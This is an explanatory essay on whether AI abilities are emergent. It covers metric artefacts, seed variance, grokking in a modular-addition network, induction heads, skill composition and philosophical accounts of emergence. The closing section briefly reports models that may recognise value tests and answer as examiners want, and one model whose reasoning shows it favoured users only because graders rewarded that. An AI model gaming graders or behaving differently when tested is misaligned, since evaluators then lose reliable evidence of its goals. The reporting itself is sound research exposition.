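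A jump during training does not have to produce a jump between model sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks such as counting and addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds. At some sizes, the models split into one cluster that succeeded and another that failed, with few in between. As size increased, the probability of a model landing in the successful cluster rose smoothly.

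If the probability of success is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes, a developer who trains one model at each size may well see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another developer using different seeds might place the threshold at a different size. The clusters of successful and failed runs remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so the metric didn't create them. Since the largest models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, developers usually see one draw from a distribution they know little about.

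Berti and colleagues describe two other studies from 2025. The two findings seem to disagree but are compatible. Gu and colleagues trained models on web pages mixed with a small number of invented biographies, and found that models below a certain size learned almost none of the biographical facts. The transition was also sharp when they measured it by loss. Sun and Wang analysed two sets of results from a public leaderboard, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But those models came from many developers and were trained very differently. If each model family improved abruptly at a different size, pooling them would produce a gradual curve.

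By late 2026, specialists generally accepted that metrics explain some jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, takes this view. It lists sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations, but leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the 2023 critique and therefore uses continuous internal measures, but still reports discontinuities.

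### Smooth, predicted and deducible

The 2023 critique shows that a steep curve of exact-match or multiple-choice scores is weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model. Anyone who claims such a change should at least rescore the same answers with a continuous measure, use enough questions to detect low accuracy, and train more than one model at each size. The metric explanation can also fail these tests. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes fitting a continuous score on the smaller models, using it to predict where the benchmark score will rise sharply, and checking the prediction. If the continuous score also jumps, the choice of metric does not explain the abruptness.

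Schaeffer and colleagues were careful to claim only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and they wrote that nothing in the paper ruled out real ones. Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments didn't test the British emergentists' doctrine, although his remark sounds like an answer to it.

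Broad thought nobody could deduce the smell of ammonia, yet the smell gets stronger gradually as more of the gas reaches the nose. A clock strikes suddenly, at a time that anyone who knows its mechanism can work out. Whether an ability appears gradually or suddenly is therefore poor evidence of whether it follows from a model's parts.

A smooth curve does not mean that anyone predicted the ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes the mirage argument to be mainly about unpredictability. On this reading, if people call a behaviour emergent because they can't predict it, and a different metric makes it more predictable, then the emergence was an illusion. But the forecaster has to choose the right metric before the large model exists, and then convert a forecast on that metric into a forecast of the ability that matters. In 2022 Wei and colleagues had loss curves that were already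 improving while scores on six tasks were still near chance, but they could not use the curves to predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply.

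## What happens inside a model when an ability appears suddenly?

Heitler and London explained the bond in the hydrogen molecule by starting from electrons and nuclei. A comparable explanation of an AI ability would start from a network's parameters and show how they produce the right answers and why the ability appeared when it did. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the calculations inside trained networks. They have one advantage over the chemists, because they can read every parameter and repeat every step exactly, but a list of several million numbers doesn't explain anything by itself.

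### Adding on a clock face

The most complete explanation so far concerns a tiny network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 plus 50 is 37, because the count returns to 0 after 112. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden, delayed improvement grokking.

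The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Turning a clock hand by the angle for a and then by the angle for b leaves it pointing at the answer, and a hand that passes the top starts again by itself. The network does this with sines and cosines:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the hand goes round as a runs through all 113 hours.
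2. It combines them using the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

With a single value of k, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number one above it scores about −2.

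Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in its main processing layer with simple formulas made of sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output badly hurt its performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. When they blocked the ten signals that carry the five sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

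Knowing the method also let them follow its growth during training, mainly through two measures. The restricted loss shows how well the network does if its output keeps only the five frequencies, and the excluded loss shows how well it does on the training sums with those frequencies removed. Both changed well before accuracy jumped.

| Passes through the data | What happens inside | Unseen sums |
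|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the training sums | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The clock method gradually forms | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Sudden improvement |

The network had therefore built the clock method before it showed in the test results. The jump came when the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking the parameters, drove this change because the clock method gets the answers right with smaller parameters than memorising needs. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never grokked. With enough training data there was no delay, though the loss still fell sharply.

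This account of how the finished network adds is at least as thorough as Heitler and London's account of the hydrogen molecule. But Heitler and London used no measurements of hydrogen molecules, whereas Nanda and colleagues found the clock method by studying a network that already had it. Their work is closer to that of Jacob and Monod, who analyzed a living cell's response to lactose and found ordinary chemistry at each step. Nanda and colleagues could calculate the two measures only because they knew which five frequencies the network would end up using, and they say they had no way of predicting when the jump would come.

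Later work did produce a prediction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between two circuits (groups of connected parts that together carry out a calculation), one that memorises and a more efficient one that generalises. Memorising becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, so a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on few enough examples, and experiments confirmed this.

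### Induction heads

Language models learn something like a copying rule: if B followed A earlier in a text, B is likely to follow A again. Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, do the copying. It takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each token with the token before it. The second, called an induction head, finds an earlier token marked with the current one and raises the probability that the earlier token will come next.

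Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. The final figure was about the same for models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

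Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall training loss showed a small bump. The models' predictions changed as the copying rule implies. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

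Timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement. One-layer models can't form induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, and these models never gained much from context. Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single head could match tokens by what came before them. With this change, one-layer models made the same improvement, and deeper models made it sooner. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit of context.

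The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues ran no switching-off experiments on them and had as few as 15 saved copies per training run. Models may learn at this point how to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

Baherwani and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in the Pythia models. They took the first saved copy of a model that could do a task, recorded its attention patterns, and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 attention heads restored most of the missing performance. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, nudging attention towards the right inputs from the start made the network learn smoothly and almost at once. Apparently, the rest of the model was nearly ready before the ability appeared, and the delay came from not having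 learned which inputs to attend to.

A model's performance can change sharply without a sharp change in any one part. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction circuits formed. Yet according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many of the heads developed gradually, and the sharp drop came from their combined, largely additive effect.

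### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Induction heads are unusual because their arrival shows up in the model's overall loss. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic, by contrast, would barely change the loss curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this smooth curve may consist almost entirely of jumps too small to see.

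They suppose that predicting text depends on a huge number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then a model that has learned n of them has

avoidable loss ∝ n^(−α)

This is a scaling law. If α is 0.4, for example, each doubling of the number of quanta cuts the avoidable loss by 24%. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with model size in the same way.

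Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to check that this could happen. In each of its 500 tasks, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 binary digits held an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks were much more common than others. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. They mostly learned the common tasks first.

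This would also explain why models sometimes start answering many of a benchmark's questions correctly at about the same size, which a scoring cutoff can't explain. The questions may all depend on one skill, or on several that are about equally common in the training text. If the skills differed widely in how common they were, scores would rise gradually.

Real language models fit the theory less well. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, terms borrowed from genetics. Enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve, so it is hard to count gradual improvement as evidence against the theory. The researchers acknowledge that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation. They had only one run at each size,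 so some of the apparent jumps could be noise.

They tried to find the quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters mattered for predicting them. One group contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with the −1.08 that the theory implied. This is encouraging but far from a confirmation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time. It offers an alternative, the Domino model, which predicts this more accurately but doesn't fully describe scaling either.

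### Skills that multiply

Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent, but an induction head is useless without the head that supplies its information. Many abilities probably depend on several skills at once, which is another reason an ability can appear suddenly.

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied small image generators that drew circles or triangles, in red or blue, large or small. The training pictures covered only some of the eight combinations. The models first learned to reproduce those, then combinations that differed from them in one feature, and finally combinations that differed in two. Success on the new combinations came suddenly, although the separate skills of changing shape, colour and size had been improving for some time.

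A simple formula gives the idea. If a model has a chance p of picking up each skill at every training step, and a task needs n skills, then the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

Suppose p is 1%. After 100 steps the model has any given skill with a probability of 63%, but all ten skills with a probability of only 1%. After 400 steps the figures are 98% and 83%. The calculation resembles the one for exact-match accuracy, where every token has to be right, but here it describes what the model has learned rather than how someone marks its answers. In practice, the effects of learning and marking are hard to separate. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right, so some of the steepness comes from the measurement. They also warn against applying their results directly to large models.

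Theories of how models combine skills differ on whether the ability appears suddenly. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) estimates that if a model is reasonably good at single skills, a model ten times larger will be about as good at combining pairs of them, and one a hundred times larger will be about as good at combining sets of four. The ability therefore improves steadily with size, and there is no particular size at which it begins. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a different definition and finds a threshold of training compute above which a model can combine most pairs of skills.

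All of these accounts assume that a model with the separate skills can combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this by adding skills one at a time to language models whose own parameters stay fixed. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. Most of the added skills worked almost perfectly alone. When the models had to apply two in one go, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When they wrote down the intermediate result before applying the second skill, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

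Multiplying the separate success rates would have given a far better score than 7.6%. As with Broad's two taps, we can't predict the result from what each skill does alone without a rule for how they combine. After one model had learned to combine skills with particular partners, its typical accuracy was 98%, but it fell to 12.7% when those partners were replaced with separately trained versions that did the same job.

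These skills were added to existing models of at most 7 billion parameters, and skills that develop together during ordinary training may combine better. The added skills did combine well with operations that the models could already perform and that were practised alongside them in training. Even so, the multiplying formula is at best a guide to abilities whose parts the model has learned to combine.

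### One size, several outcomes

The number and order of skills don't explain everything, because two networks with the same design and training data can end up different inside. The split that Zhao and colleagues found between successful and failed runs is an example. In their addition experiment, they trained 200 transformers of each size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits.

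Some runs abruptly began to succeed once a model had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs failed until models were larger. A researcher who does only one run at each size is likely to notice only the size at which most runs succeed, so smaller models may seem unable to learn the task.

Averages across runs also mislead. If six runs in ten score 100% and the rest score zero, the average is 60%, but no single run scores close to that. On a counting task, average accuracy even fell over part of the range of model sizes as models grew, because fewer runs succeeded, not because the successful runs got worse.

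The groups can also differ in the rule they have learned. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. English speakers turn "the child who can swim will win" into a question by moving "will", the main auxiliary verb, to the front. A network could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which gives "can the child who swim will win?" Most six-layer networks learned the English rule and scored 100% on test sentences like this one, but some learned the first-auxiliary rule and scored zero. Both kinds of network had done equally well on the training examples.

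To study larger models with less compute, Zhao and colleagues also took a Qwen language model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, and retrained each version on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. When a tenth of the text was exam questions, some versions scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the rest scored 25% or more. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every version scored about as well as guessing or better. These models were partly reset rather than trained from scratch, so the results are only indirect evidence about ordinary training runs.

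Chance may matter less for other abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work by van der Wal and colleagues, who found that most abilities appeared at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs were very different.

### Are these phase transitions?

Many researchers describe sudden learning as a phase transition, like water freezing. The comparison is most exact for grokking. Rubin and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network and found two competing stable states, one for memorising and one for the general rule. As conditions change, the second becomes more stable than the first, much as ice becomes more stable than water below freezing point.

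Other papers use the term "phase transition" more loosely. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* follows one network of 3.6 million parameters as it learns to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, the length of its words and the number of real words changed abruptly as fragments gave way to recognisable words, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This adds to the evidence that a smooth loss curve can hide a change in behaviour. However, the study covers only one small model and one small text, and its measures describe what the model writes, so they don't show which parts of the network changed.

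Studies of models' internals have found changes that come before an ability becomes visible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two such studies. Chen and colleagues found that attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before a model improved on a grammar test, and that suppressing this structure delayed the improvement. Zucchet and colleagues saw circuits for recalling facts form while the model's factual knowledge was hardly improving.

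### How far this reaches in frontier models

For decades chemists could not carry out accurate calculations for larger molecules. Interpretability researchers who have a large model's parameters can calculate exactly what it will do by running it, but the calculation doesn't explain its behavior. Coulson made a similar complaint about chemistry, saying that accurate calculations of bond strengths explained very little.

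Explaining modular addition so fully took a great deal of manual work on a network with one layer and one task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that finding detailed circuits can still take more computing power than is practical for frontier models. Less demanding methods do work on larger models. One is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect a piece of information in a network's internal activity. But detecting information doesn't show how the model uses it.

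To get more detail, researchers often train a second, more readable network to imitate the first one's internal steps. Training one for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of processor time. The imitation may also produce the same outputs through different steps, so the original could contain a dangerous mechanism even if researchers find none in the imitation.

Many newer models add to the difficulty because they split some layers into sub-networks called experts, from 8 to more than 256, and use only a few for each token. Researchers usually test a circuit by changing one part and watching the effect. In these models, the change may also switch on different experts in later layers, so it is hard to tell whether the change itself or the switch in experts produced the result.

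No one has shown that the numerical findings about grokking also hold for large language models, which train on far more data and repeat it far less. Almost all the evidence that internal changes come before an ability appears is also retrospective, because researchers identified a mechanism in the finished model and then traced it back through copies saved during training. To use such a change as a warning, a developer would have to recognise a mechanism while it was still forming, without a finished example to compare it with.

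## Are emergent AI abilities strongly or only weakly emergent?

Language models almost certainly have no strongly emergent abilities, meaning abilities that nobody could deduce from a model's parts, even with unlimited time and computing power. The models are computer programs, and a sufficiently patient person could work through any of their calculations by hand. Researchers can't yet explain most of what large models do, but that doesn't make the models' abilities strongly emergent.

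### The argument from arithmetic

The argument has five steps:

1. Four things together fix a language model's output: its parameters, its input, the arithmetic the computer does, and any random numbers the program uses to choose between likely tokens.
2. Someone could know all four. Developers have the parameters and can record the input and the random numbers, and the arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition.
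3. Anyone who knew all four could calculate the output.
4. An ability is a pattern in a model's outputs. GPT-3 can add three-digit numbers in the sense that it gets about 80% of such sums right, so someone who calculated its answers to enough sums would discover the ability.
5. The ability therefore follows in principle from the model's parts and their interactions, so it is not strongly emergent.

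The calculation in step 3 would be far too long to do by hand. The largest GPT-3 model does roughly 350 billion operations for each token, so a person doing one a second would need about 11,000 years to produce a single token. Broad introduced his archangel because he expected difficulties of this kind, which he called "a trivial qualification".

Step 4 needs more care because some abilities depend on things outside the model. Whether a model can break into a computer or persuade a person depends partly on how the computer or person responds, so the archangel would need to know these responses too. Bedau treats outside influences and chance events as "external conditions", which the person making a derivation is allowed to know. Even without knowing these conditions, the archangel could work out how the model would react to each possible response.

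Chalmers took a similar view of neural networks in a note he wrote as a student, which is attached to his 2002 paper. He listed them with the Game of Life among the standard examples of emergence, and said that in all these examples the high-level properties can be deduced from the low-level ones, "perhaps with great difficulty".

### What would refute it

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, which may seem to contradict step 1. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the program picks each token at random according to probabilities the model assigns. Always picking the most probable token should remove the variation, but even then commercial services give varying answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is.

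Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests at once, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds. The result looks random to an individual user, but the server gives the same output whenever it receives the same set of requests.

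*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also reports outputs that were identical to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an open-source system that gives repeatable results even when it picks tokens at random. This is possible because computers usually generate "random" numbers from a seed by a fixed rule.

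The argument would fail if a computer running a model did not follow the rules of its own arithmetic. Suppose a processor multiplied correctly in spreadsheets and small models but gave different results in models above a certain size, and those models lost an ability when engineers corrected the results. The engineers would have found something like McLaughlin's configurational force, which acts only when the parts form the right kind of whole.

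A mismatch alone would prove little. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that the same model, with the same input and seed, can give different outputs on different chips, and that these small differences can accumulate over a training run and produce a different model. An investigator would have to rule out rounding, faulty hardware and software bugs. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the check is simple on a fixed setup, because a verifier can rerun the model and see whether the results are exactly equal.

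In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made the same check possible for training. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and published its training text, its code and a copy of the model saved every hundred steps. Their software makes different kinds of chip add numbers in the same order and round them in the same way, and it calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Anyone with an ordinary computer can therefore repeat a training step and compare the result bit for bit. The comparison was meant to expose hidden training data and back doors, but it would also expose a departure from arithmetic. Nobody is known to have found a departure that ordinary causes couldn't explain.

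### Broad's test, from two starting points

Broad's test is whether someone could deduce the properties of a whole from its structure and from what its parts do separately or "in other wholes". For an AI model, the answer depends on what that person knows at the start.

If the archangel starts with the model's own parameters, the parts are artificial neurons, and the parameters specify how they are connected. The archangel can study calculators to learn how computers multiply and add, so it doesn't need to have seen a language model. This puts the model in the same class as Broad's clock.

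Training is also arithmetic, so the archangel could start with the training text, the code and the seed, and calculate the parameters from those. This answers the possible objection that starting with the parameters is too easy because training has already put the ability into them. Hendry makes a similar complaint about chemists who fix the nuclei of a molecule in place before they calculate its properties.

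Now suppose the archangel has studied only smaller models. These are Broad's "other wholes", like the other compounds of silver that a chemist might examine before seeing silver chloride. Broad allowed that silver might have "latent" properties that appear only in the presence of chlorine. An artificial neuron has no such properties, because in a network of any size it multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple function. If the archangel also learns how the larger model is built and trained, it can calculate what that model will do.

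Without these details, the archangel may be unable to make the deduction. The larger model might learn from different text, and Zhao and colleagues found that even the seed can determine whether a network learns a task. But the archangel would then be missing facts about the new model, not an extra law of nature. Broad's definition always assumes that the archangel knows the parts of the new whole and how they are arranged.

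Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities resembles this part of Broad's test. As Berti and colleagues quote it, nobody would have "directly predicted" such abilities by extending a scaling law from small models. Broad, however, required the deduction to fail even in theory, for someone with the most complete knowledge of the other wholes. Here, that would include every parameter of every smaller model and how each parameter changed during training. Wei and colleagues' definition requires only one forecasting method to fail, as a straight line did for GPT-3's three-digit addition.

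Krakauer and colleagues quote a stronger version, in which the abilities are absent from smaller models and "thus they cannot be predicted" by simple extrapolation. That follows only if the forecaster relies on the scores alone and has no theory of what the task requires.

Another problem with the definition is that whether an ability counts as emergent depends partly on which other models people have built. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues that if developers had only built large models, nobody would know which abilities smaller ones lacked. The definition would then give no way to call any ability emergent, even though the large models would be the same.

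Broad remarked that chemists and physiologists are "forced in practice to behave as if" the things they study had emergent properties, whether or not the properties really are emergent. Developers who have to test each new model to find out what it can do are in a similar position, even if every ability is deducible in principle.

### Does anyone have to run the training?

Bedau's kind of weak emergence is more demanding than Chalmers's, because it requires that nobody could derive the property except by simulation. In a training run, the system's state is the model's parameters, and the rule for changing them is roughly

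θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · g(θₜ, xₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the parameters at step t, xₜ is the text used at that step, g is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and η is the size of the step. (Most real training rules also take account of earlier steps.) Each step needs the result of the one before, as in the Game of Life.

The final values of the parameters probably meet Bedau's test. Havlík cites experiments by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing new values for all of them. Nobody knows a formula that would skip the intermediate steps of training. Auditors of Open-1B can check different parts of the training run at the same time, but only because Donaghy and colleagues had already completed the whole run and published the saved copies. Without those copies, anyone who wanted the final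 parameters would have to repeat the run from the beginning.

Abilities are a harder case, because many different sets of parameters can produce the same ability. The details of a training run may be extremely sensitive to small changes even when its result is predictable, just as we can predict the pressure of a gas without predicting the path of every molecule. Most abilities in the Pythia models appeared at similar stages of training regardless of the random seed.

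Some abilities of trained models clearly fail the test. For example, once researchers know that Nanda and colleagues' network does modular addition by combining rotations around a circle, they can work out its answers without running it.

For most abilities, nobody has proved that training is the only way to derive them. Bedau doesn't think such a proof is necessary. He has none for the R pentomino either, and relies on the fact that no one has found a shortcut. He has a stronger argument for the Game of Life as a whole. Its patterns can form a general-purpose computer, and a theorem shows that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no method can tell, for every pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This argument doesn't apply to AI training, because a training run stops after a set number of steps and completing it reveals the result. The evidence that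 there is no shortcut for deriving abilities is therefore fairly thin, and consists mostly of failed forecasts that used crude methods.

Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, proposes a related definition: a process is emergent if no shorter calculation could replace simulating it. He argues that whether one exists is an objective fact about the process, however clever the observer is. Not everyone thinks such definitions are worth having. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Epstein described Bedau's definition as an attempt to "preserve a 'mystery gap'" between a system and its parts. Bedau says that with complete information one could predict weakly emergent states with certainty, and he acknowledges that this departs from what Broad meant by emergence.

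A property can pass Bedau's test and still be easy to forecast. He gives the example of random starting patterns in the Game of Life, most of which soon produce a glider. For most of these patterns, the only way to be sure is to run them, but someone who has run thousands can measure how often gliders appear and reliably estimate the chance that the next pattern will produce one. That estimate comes from observing other patterns rather than from a derivation from the rule. A scaling law for loss is similar, since researchers fit it to completed training runs.

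### Havlík's objection

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* is the most direct argument against treating language models' abilities as deducible. Havlík writes that a detailed description of each neuron's activity gives no satisfactory way, "in principle and even more so in practice", to deduce how a network generalises. He calls the network's abilities and its neurons' activity symmetrically irreducible, because nobody can analytically derive either from the other. He compares this with thermodynamics, where some philosophers think that the usual textbook derivation of the laws from the motion of molecules relies on information from experiments with whole gases.

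But Havlík also accepts that a trained network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input. Anyone who has the parameters can then calculate what it will do, so his objection can't apply to every kind of deduction. The objection makes sense if "analytically" means "by a formula, without going through the steps". In that case he is describing Bedau's weak emergence, and he cites Bedau and suggests that a similar principle might apply to neural networks.

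The comparison with thermodynamics has a similar limit. It may be impossible to derive a neat general law about gases from molecules alone, or one about what networks learn. Neither failure would mean that a particular gas or network does something its parts don't account for.

Havlík modifies Bedau's definition, preferring to say that abilities appear only through "realisation", not simulation. This matters in practice because an exact simulation of a language model writes the same text as the original, whereas a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Deriving a dangerous ability by simulation would therefore also create it.

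### Emergence as a shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues disagree with the usual account for almost the opposite reason. They think researchers have called language models emergent too readily, and that familiar ideas such as learning and compression describe most of the results well enough.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system. A "knowledge-out" system, such as a fluid, has many simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules and together produce complicated behaviour. A "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, gets most of its complexity from its surroundings and changes its parts one by one to suit them. Chalmers wrote in his student note that neural networks give a feeling of "something for nothing", since both their parts and the way people combine them are simple. Krakauer and colleagues would answer that the more information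 about the world the training text contains, the less remarkable it is that the model can use it.

On this view, test scores are not enough to show emergence in a knowledge-in system. Researchers have to look inside the system for the shorter description that emergence requires. A sudden rise in performance doesn't show that such a description exists. A program may fail until its programmer adds the last missing line, but nobody calls the finished program emergent for that reason.

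One of Krakauer and colleagues' possible examples is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, but researchers found that its internal activity represented the state of the board, which looks like a compact model of the game. Krakauer and colleagues remain cautious because another study found that the supposed model was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and because they see only weak evidence that the network uses the model to choose moves.

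The modular addition network seems a better example, since a few sines and cosines can replace most of the neurons in its main processing layer. Researchers have found nothing comparable yet for most abilities of large language models. Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence for emergence in these models provocative but incomplete.

None of this supports strong emergence. A shorter description is useful because it saves work, and the longer calculation is still available to anyone who can carry it out.

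### Strong emergence elsewhere

Broad wrote that he knew "no reason whatever" why unpredictable kinds of behaviour shouldn't appear at certain levels of complexity, and some philosophers still think this is possible in nature. Hendry thinks it may happen in molecules. Chalmers thinks quantum mechanics is the best place to look for it. On some interpretations, a quantum system normally follows Schrödinger's equation but jumps to a definite state when someone measures it. If "measurement" turned out to mean some special large-scale arrangement, a law about wholes would change how their parts behave.

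Computer chips consist of molecules and work by quantum mechanics, but these possibilities would affect AI only if they made chips miscalculate. The argument from arithmetic starts from how transistors behave, which engineers know from experience. Similarly, a clockmaker can predict what a clock will do from the stiffness of its spring, whether or not anyone could deduce the stiffness of steel from iron and carbon atoms.

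Consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence that Chalmers accepts. On his view, if a language model were conscious, nobody could deduce this from its parameters. Broad's archangel could predict every word the model would write about the colour red and still not know whether the model experienced anything.

But Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. A new quality could accompany a physical process without changing it, while emergent behaviour would require the parts to move in ways the ordinary laws don't predict. If a computer follows a model's arithmetic, the model will write the text that the arithmetic gives, whether or not it is conscious. If consciousness changed even one token, repeating the calculation would reveal the difference. Chalmers's view matters to the question of whether AI systems can suffer, but it doesn't make a model's abilities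 any less deducible.

### Gradual and abrupt cases

Abrupt abilities need not be strongly emergent, though people often assume they are. The physicist Ross McKenzie's cross-disciplinary survey *Emergence* defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie says nobody has established that discontinuity, unpredictability or irreducibility is either necessary or sufficient for novelty. The table therefore separates strength from abruptness, and counts a property as weakly emergent if it meets either Chalmers's or Bedau's definition.

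| | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | Language models' skill at making recommendations; the temperature of a gas | The delayed success of the modular addition network; the largest cluster in a random network |
| **Strong** | None known in AI; elsewhere, the smell of ammonia growing stronger, if Broad was right | None known in AI; elsewhere, the jump of a quantum system during measurement, on some disputed interpretations |

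The examples of temperature and random networks come from *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025). A single molecule has no temperature, because temperature depends on the average energy of many molecules. Temperature becomes well defined gradually as the number of molecules, N, grows, because chance fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√N, from about 10% for a hundred molecules to 0.1% for a million.

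Random networks, made by joining random pairs from a very large number of points, change much more sharply. If each point has 0.9 connections on average, the largest connected cluster contains a negligible share of the points. At 1.1 connections it contains about 18% of them, and at 1.5 about 58%. The change begins at an average of exactly one connection per point, and mathematicians can derive that threshold without building any networks.

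## Do goals and values emerge in AI models as abilities do?

An emergent goal is a stable tendency to pursue some outcome that developers did not intend to train. Goals have no answer key as addition does, so researchers have to infer them from what a model chooses in many different situations.

A single choice reveals little about a model's goals, because different goals can lead to the same action. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin, but that learned to run to the right instead. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so both goals produced the same behaviour, and someone had to move the coin to tell them apart.

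Language models may also recognise that they are being tested. A model that suspects a test of its values can give the answer it thinks the examiners want, whereas recognising a maths test doesn't help it get the sums right. Højmark and colleagues gave models tasks in which users wanted one thing and the grader, the program that scores a model's work, rewarded another. Judged by its answer alone, one model would have looked loyal to users, but according to its written reasoning, it sided with them because graders would reward that.

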